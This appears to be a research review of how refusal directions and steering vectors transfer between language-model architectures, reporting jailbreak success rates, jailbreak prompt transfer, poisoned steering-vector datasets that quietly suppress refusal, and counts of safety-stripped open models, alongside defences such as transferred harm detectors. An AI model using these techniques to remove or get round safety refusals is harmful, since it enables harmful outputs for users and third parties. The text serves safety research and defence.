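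Suppose that two harmful prompts have activations (4, 6) and (6, 4) in the target model, and two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). Weighting these activations by ½, ½, −½ and −½ and adding them gives the native direction, (3, 4). If the source model instead gives weights of 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5, the transferred vector is (2.8, 4.2), which has a cosine of 0.998 with the native one. The transferred vector would work almost as well as the native direction, even though the source model contributed little more than information about which prompts are harmful.

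### Six transfers between transformers and Mamba models

With this flexible map, Bosco and Srinivasan tested transfer both ways between three pairs of models. The pairs included Falcon3-Mamba, a second, independently trained state-space model. They suppressed each refusal direction while the target model answered 200 harmful requests, and a judge model decided which answers were unsafe. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The last column is the retention ratio, calculated here from their results.

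| Source → target | No steering | Native direction | Transferred direction | Random direction | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 | 84% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 8.0 | 159% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 84% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 143% |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 61% |
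| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 | 108% |

The transferred direction beat the random one in all six cases. The result for Falcon-Mamba to Mistral is less striking than the others because Mistral already answered about a quarter of the requests without steering. The random direction raised that only slightly, to 27%, while the transferred direction raised it to 60%.

In the three transfers into transformers, the transferred direction did better than the native one. Between 77% and 100% of the replies passed a coherence check, so gibberish doesn't seem to explain this. The native directions may have been poor. In Llama, suppressing the native direction made only about half the requests succeed. When Arditi and colleagues did the same in the closely related Llama-3 8B, just 15% of replies were judged safe. The two studies used different requests, so this comparison is rough.

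Bosco and Srinivasan produced the random directions by putting a random source vector through the same map, then removing the part of the result that lay along the target's refusal direction. They removed it because the map tended to bend random vectors towards refusal, with cosines of up to 0.515. Before this correction, comparison with the random direction had made the transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral look unspecific.

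The corrected control shows that disturbing the activations isn't enough to jailbreak these targets. It doesn't show whether the source's refusal direction mattered, because the correction removes the part of the vector that the map itself might have supplied. The uncorrected random vectors are the better comparison for that, because if the map turns a random vector into a partly effective jailbreak vector, some of the effect comes from the map.

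### Replacing the flexible map with a rotation

Bosco and Srinivasan tried to rule out the possibility that the map between models creates the refusal direction itself. They used a rotation, which cannot stretch the space, and argue that if a rotation works, the two models must share the direction. However, they first rescaled each number in the activations to a common spread, so the complete map does include some stretching. Without rescaling, the rotated directions from Llama and Mistral had cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and suppressing them hardly raised attack success. With rescaling, the cosine was 0.998.

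The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, for directions transferred by rotation.

| Source → target | Where in the target | No steering | Transferred direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | Mamba units | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | Mamba units | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama → RWKV-6 | Units that mix tokens | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama → Zamba2 | Mamba units | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
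| Llama → Zamba2 | Attention units | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

In Falcon-Mamba, the rotated directions worked about as well as the native direction, which reached 41.5%. This fits Murphy and Brostow's results, in which rotations moved single-word vectors nearly as well as linear maps did.

But a rotation can create the target's refusal direction too, because it can turn any single direction into any other. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) whatever the two directions represent. A rotation is restrictive only when it must align many directions at once. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts, so the difference between the two groups was probably one of the largest patterns in the data. A rotation fitted that way will align the refusal directions of almost any two models that separate the groups. In RWKV-6, the rotated direction and the native one had a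 cosine of 1.00, so suppressing one was practically the same experiment as suppressing the other.

### Mismatched prompts and unfamiliar categories

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether the transfer depends on pairing the prompts correctly. They fitted a rotation on activations from source and target models reading different prompts, then used it to move a harm probe from a transformer into Falcon-Mamba. The probe's AUC fell from 1.00 with correct pairs to 0.33, so it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only a third of the time, worse than chance. Similar controls gave AUCs of 0.43 in RWKV-6 and 0.52 in Zamba2.

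This shows that not just any rotation would work. However, mismatching the prompts also means that harmful prompts in one model are no longer consistently paired with harmful prompts in the other, and that pairing alone might be enough to align the directions. A stricter control would mismatch prompts only within each group, pairing each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt. If the probe still transferred, fitting the map would require only the labels, not matched prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan don't report this test.

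They also held out one category of harmful prompt at a time, fitted everything on the other seven, and tested the probes on the category left out. The transferred probe did well on the same categories as Falcon-Mamba's own probe, and both did worse on the discrimination category (AUCs of 0.75 and 0.78). The two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across categories. The researchers argue that a map that had only found the target's own refusal direction would not reproduce the target's pattern of hard and easy categories.

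That argument doesn't work, because the target's own probe is also a direction in the target, and it does poorly on discrimination. A map that rebuilt the same direction would do poorly there too, so the scores would match even if the objection were right. The experiment does show that the transferred probe works on kinds of harm that weren't used to fit the map, which is useful in practice.

A map fitted on text unrelated to harm would be a better test of a shared representation, since it would have little chance to learn which prompts are harmful.

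### Maps fitted on ordinary instructions

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, came closer to such a test. They used seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 8 billion parameters, giving 42 ordered pairs, 30 of them between families. They trained each map between models' activations on about a thousand general conversations, without contrasting harmful and harmless prompts.

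Their map is more flexible than a matrix. It predicts each layer of one model from a mixture of the other model's layers, and the mixture changes with the prompt. To suppress refusal, they mapped the receiving model's activations into the space of the model that supplied the refusal vector, applied the vector there, and mapped the resulting change back.

On three public sets of harmful requests, this map raised attack success more than any other map tested. The result suggests that refusal can transfer between families without a map that has learned the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The evidence is incomplete because the main comparison averages over all 42 model pairs, including those within one family, and does not include a random direction as a control. Maps to and from Gemma also predicted activations less accurately than the others, so the average may hide pairs with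 weak transfer.

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, January 2026), a single-author preprint, reports reduced refusal across eight pairs of models. One of the targets is an undisclosed internal model, so outsiders can't check the result for that model.

### Where the transfer was weak

Of the successful transfers, the one to RWKV-6 is the least certain. Suppressing the transferred direction raised attack success from 3.0% to 54.7%, but a random direction raised it to 32.3%. The steered model's replies are hard to judge because it often apologised and then either complied or fell into repetition. Two human raters, who did not know which direction had produced which reply, found a much wider gap, counting 17 of 28 replies as successful attacks with the transferred direction and 1 of 17 with the random one. Those samples are small, but they suggest that the judge model overstated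 the random direction's effect. RWKV-6 also has only one safety-trained version, so nobody can yet repeat the test on a second.

In Zamba2, suppressing the refusal direction in the Mamba units raised attack success from 8.9% to 93.3%. Suppressing it in the attention units raised attack success to only 16.7%, with a margin of error that overlapped with that of the random direction. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the effect was smaller in the attention units because the model has so few attention layers. They estimate that the total refusal signal is about seven times as large across the Mamba units as across the attention units. They haven't tested this explanation by changing the signal directly.

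The settings for an intervention don't transfer as well as the direction does. For Zamba2's Mamba units, Bosco and Srinivasan first reused the strength that had made the model refuse. Attack success was 100% with the transferred direction and 85% with the random one, but only 68% and 42% of the replies were coherent. A weaker intervention kept most replies coherent and left a large gap between the two directions. Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba also needed different settings. With the layer-selection rule and strength that had worked for Falcon-Mamba, about a third of Falcon3-Mamba's replies became incoherent.

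The evidence for transfer by rotation is also limited to certain settings, because it shows transfer only from transformers to other architectures. In the opposite direction, from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, the judge scored 92.5% of replies as successful attacks, but only 3.0% were coherent, so Bosco and Srinivasan rightly don't count this as a success.

### Transferred directions as harm detectors

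Transferred refusal directions can also help defenders. When Bosco and Srinivasan mapped a refusal direction from Llama and added it to Falcon-Mamba, attack success under a simple jailbreak template fell from 97.0% to 28.5%. A direction from Mistral cut it to 29.5%. Adding a mapped direction to a transformer helped little, which they attribute to where they added it.

Detection may be more useful than steering. The steering defence, which adds the target model's own refusal direction whenever a detector flags a request, did no better than returning a fixed refusal to the same flagged requests. A developer with a new type of model might therefore need only the detector, and may be able to transfer most of it from an older model.

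One experiment compared two detectors built from the same small set of labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba. The first used the difference of means from those prompts alone. The second used the prompts to fit a map from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, then carried over a direction found in Llama with many more labelled prompts. Both detectors were tested on a category of harm missing from the small set, and the test was repeated for eight categories.

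With 64 labelled prompts and a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests, the transferred detector caught 74.2% of harmful requests, 11.4 percentage points more than the 62.8% caught by the locally trained one. When the limit on false alarms was 1%, the gain was about 8 points. The transferred detector also had a higher average AUC at every number of prompts tested, from 4 to 64, but only by 0.03 to 0.05.

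Both detectors are weighted sums of Falcon-Mamba's activations on the same few prompts. The transferred one may work better because its weights come from a model exposed to many more examples of harm. The objection that the map builds the target's own direction matters much less here, since a defender only needs the detector to work. The transferred detector's advantage disappeared when the test prompts resembled the labelled ones, because both detectors were then almost perfect.

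A transferred detector can also miss the same jailbreaks as the target model's own detector. RWKV-6's own detector flagged every harmful prompt, but none of them once a well-known role-play jailbreak was added. A detector transferred from Llama also flagged none of the prompts with the role-play text.

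## Do transferable vectors make ready-made attack tools?

A published jailbreak steering vector would be a ready-made attack tool if a stranger could download it and get harmful answers that they couldn't easily get otherwise. The vector would have to work on the stranger's own requests and in their copy of the model, take less effort to use than computing a new one, and provide something they can't already download in another form. Vectors usually work on new requests and often work in other copies of the same model, but they save little effort and add little to what is already available.

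### New requests and other copies of the model

A well-chosen direction removes most safety refusals in the model it came from, including refusals on topics and in languages that weren't used to compute it. An attacker can easily avoid the known failures. Ivanova's Bashkir and Tajik directions worked poorly, but an attacker can use an English one. Llama-2's default system prompt undid most of the effect in the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, but anyone running their own copy can leave the prompt out.

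Vectors transfer less consistently to modified copies of a model. Quantisation, which compresses a model, barely changes the refusal direction, so a vector made for the released model should also work in a quantised copy. Fine-tuning and merging change the direction more, and after Glass and colleagues retrained their models, the models hardly used the old direction when refusing. A vector copied to a model from another family without being mapped to that model's activation space is close to useless.

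Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove why in a simplified case. Take two networks that give the same output for every input, where the second network's activations are a rotated version of the first's. Any change to the input has the same effect on both. A vector added to the activations doesn't, because it points in the wrong direction for the second network. If the rotation is random and the vector is the most effective one for the first network, then

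effect in the second network / effect in the first = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction that the first network reads its output from and a randomly rotated copy of that direction. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so with 4,096 dimensions the copied vector keeps only about 1% of its effect on average, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

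Trained networks behaved similarly. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the images that fooled some of the classifiers worked nearly as well on the others, but changes to the activations mostly failed to transfer. They also trained a prefix made of artificial embeddings instead of words until it made one language model answer harmful requests. The prefix almost never worked on other models with activations of the same length, unless the models' representations were closely aligned. This is only indirect evidence about refusal directions, because a prefix isn't a vector added at a middle layer, but it fits the near-zero cosines that Xu and Sheng measured between unrelated models.

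### Deriving a vector is easier than moving one

The main objection to the attack-tool argument is that anyone who can use a transferred vector usually doesn't need one. Someone who can add a vector to a model's activations can almost always read those activations too. The 2024 recipe requires only that access and a few hundred harmful and harmless requests, and it involves no training.

Moving a vector from another family takes more work. Sudakov and colleagues had to train a separate map for every ordered pair of models, and steering one model with another's vector took two of these maps. They treated the native vector's result as the upper bound for transfer, so the extra work normally produces a weaker attack than the native vector would. Even Bosco and Srinivasan advise anyone moving safety tools to a new architecture to re-estimate the direction there from a small set of prompts.

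Only one skilled person has to do this work, because everyone else can download the published vector. But that person could compute the target's native direction with less effort than fitting the map. Either way, the downloaded vector would be made for one particular model, so transfer between families would have contributed nothing.

A shared vector saves some effort for someone running the exact model it came from, because they don't have to look for a suitable layer and strength. That saving has shrunk because new software automates the removal of a model's safety training. Before November 2025, removing it required a working knowledge of the model's internals, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models altered in this way. After the software appeared, the number of newly altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of accounts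 producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

### When the target's own direction is hard to find

The objection is weaker where the usual method fails in the target model, because a map from another model can evidently supply a vector that is hard to extract from the target itself. In PRISM, a direction for harmful tool calls mapped from a smaller Qwen model worked far better than the larger model's own, and three of Bosco and Srinivasan's six transferred directions also beat the native ones.

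How much this helps an attacker depends on which kind of example the target model rarely produces. The recipe often fails on models that seldom refuse, but those models already answer most harmful requests, so an attacker gains little. A model that refuses nearly everything provides plenty of refusals to use as examples, and the recipe usually works. The worrying case is the one in PRISM, where the recipe needs examples of a harmful action that the target rarely takes. A smaller model that misbehaves more often could provide them.

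Even then, the attacker needs full access to the target to fit the map. They could first look for a better direction in the target itself, which may only require averaging over different requests, as Joad and colleagues found in Gemma. Transfer is therefore most likely to matter for unusual behaviours in open models, and less likely for ordinary refusals.

### Models behind an API

Customers reach closed-weight models only through the company's text interface (API), so they can't access the activations they would need to add a vector or fit a map. Sudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only on open models or when the company itself applies it.

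A company could let its customers steer a model. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, mention one that sells steering as a service. But the service runs on two Llama models whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't expose a closed model.

Jailbreak prompts don't have this limitation, because a prompt is just text. In a 2023 attack cited by Gupta and colleagues, Zou and colleagues optimised strings of text on open models and then used them successfully on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies have since replaced those models, but the same method could in principle still work. Prompt transfer is also erratic. When Gupta and colleagues optimised a string on two models that handle both images and text, then tried it on 14 others, the success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100%.

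### Which models fall for the same prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict when a prompt will transfer. They tested 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and had every model answer each prompt ten times.

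A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's strength in the source model was its average score over the ten answers. The prompt counted as successful in the target model if the best of the ten answers scored at least 0.5. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues used AUC to measure how well strength in the source predicted success in the target.

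They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs but only 190 distinct comparisons, because both measures are the same in either direction. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't guarantee safety. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, only six models are that large, and three of those are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so this is weak evidence of a trend with size.

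Another experiment suggests that similarity helps cause transfer. Angell and colleagues fine-tuned one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models agreed on about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The fine-tuning could have changed other things too, but it didn't include the other model's responses to harmful requests.

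Rotating a model's activations doesn't change which ones are nearest to each other. Two models can therefore score as very similar and be jailbroken by the same prompts even if their refusal directions are nearly at right angles. A steering vector copied from one would then fail on the other.

Vectors can still be used indirectly to attack closed models. In one test, Angell and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in the imitator as a step towards making stronger prompts for the other model. The vector didn't have to transfer, because they applied it only to the imitator, which they had full access to.

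### Altered models are already available

Someone who wants an open model that doesn't refuse can download one. On Hugging Face, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had removed the safety training by ablating refusal directions, fine-tuning or other methods. Other people had repackaged these as 8,164 compressed copies, many of them small enough to run on a home computer. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies.

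These figures are rough. A language model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its decisions against human labels. The survey counts pages on Hugging Face, not distinct models, which inflates the total, but it leaves out other sites and private copies. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used broader search terms. It collected 17,104 models and, according to 10a Labs, identified about 11,000 of them as uncensored. The two studies use different definitions, so comparing their totals doesn't show a trend, but both found thousands of altered models.

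In a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, models altered to comply with unsafe requests did so 74.1% of the time.

A vector's remaining advantage is that it might be small enough to fit in a message, while an altered model takes up several gigabytes and the website hosting it can take it down. However, taking down an original leaves its copies in place. Removing the accounts that repackage models might achieve more, since three of them made 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three or its 936 copies. 10a Labs says those models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

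Convenience seems to affect the use of altered models more than supply does. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before there was software to automate the removal of safety training, and it coincided with improvements in a service that makes the models easy to install. A steering vector is less convenient than an altered model because the user needs the original model and software that can apply the vector. Vectors may still be useful for a newly released model that nobody has altered yet, though probably not for long.

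### Downloading steering material in good faith

Shared vectors and prompt sets can also harm people who aren't trying to jailbreak a model. Users share vectors for harmless traits, such as answering in Spanish, along with the prompts used to compute them. Popular software for running models locally accepts downloaded vectors. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that someone can tamper with the prompts so that the resulting vector produces the advertised trait but also suppresses refusal.

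The tests covered four traits (writing in Spanish, in French, in lowercase and in bold) in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. With vectors from the poisoned sets, the models gave harmful answers to between 20% and 55% of harmful requests. With vectors from the untampered sets, the rate stayed below 11% in every case except lowercase in Gemma, where it reached 25%. That vector also worked poorly for its intended purpose, producing lowercase text only 14% of the time.

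A careful user's checks would mostly miss the problem. In six of the eight cases, the poisoned vector produced its advertised trait about as often as the clean one. Recomputing the vector from the texts doesn't help, because the attacker changed the texts themselves. A judge model that read the poisoned texts flagged only 17 of 960 as suspicious.

Removing the vector's component along the refusal direction worked much better. It closed about 82% of the gap in attack success between the poisoned and clean vectors, and the advertised trait changed by at most 9 percentage points. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries to avoid detection by keeping the vector's overlap with that direction small. In the one case they tested, limiting the cosine to 0.10 left this attacker with 3% of the original gain.

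The paper didn't test whether the attack transfers between models. A poisoned vector probably wouldn't work in another model family. But people can use the same poisoned prompts to compute a vector in any model, and nobody knows how much of the harmful effect would survive.

Untampered vectors can weaken refusal too, as the "Self-Awareness" vector did in Qwen 14B. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models with vectors built only from harmless data. One vector reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B. Another made the models more likely to reply in JSON, a structured data format. Both also made the models easier to jailbreak. Automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite a harmful request reached success rates of nearly 99% in some cases.

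The first result isn't very surprising, since Xiong and colleagues computed that vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies, so it is probably close to an ordinary refusal direction with the sign reversed. The JSON result is more troubling because the vector had no obvious connection to refusal. In both tests the attacker could only send text, so a company that steers its own model this way could make it easier to attack through an API.

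### Developers, evaluators and defenders

Developers of open models would gain little from keeping refusal vectors secret, because anyone with the weights can compute one. They should assume that users can switch off refusal, and test what the model can do without it before release. Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that screen requests and replies. These can protect a service that a company runs itself, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out. Companies that steer their own products should repeat their safety tests with the vector switched on, using jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

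A fingerprint may identify the family a derivative belongs to, but it doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests or whether an old vector still works. Evaluators can check both by testing the derivative with no vector, with the original model's vector and with a vector computed from the derivative itself. If the original's vector works as well as the derivative's own, an attacker can reuse a published vector; otherwise they have to compute a new one, which is only a small obstacle.

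For models behind an API, prompts are a bigger threat than vectors. When a jailbreak works on one model, Angell and colleagues' results suggest that defenders check the most similar models first, without assuming that the others are safe. Defenders also have more reason than attackers to use transfer between families, because a harm detector carried over from an older model can help when they have few labelled examples for a new one.

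People who download steering vectors, or the prompts used to make them, should test the steered model on harmful requests as well as on the advertised trait. They can also compute their model's refusal direction and remove the vector's component along that direction before steering the model.
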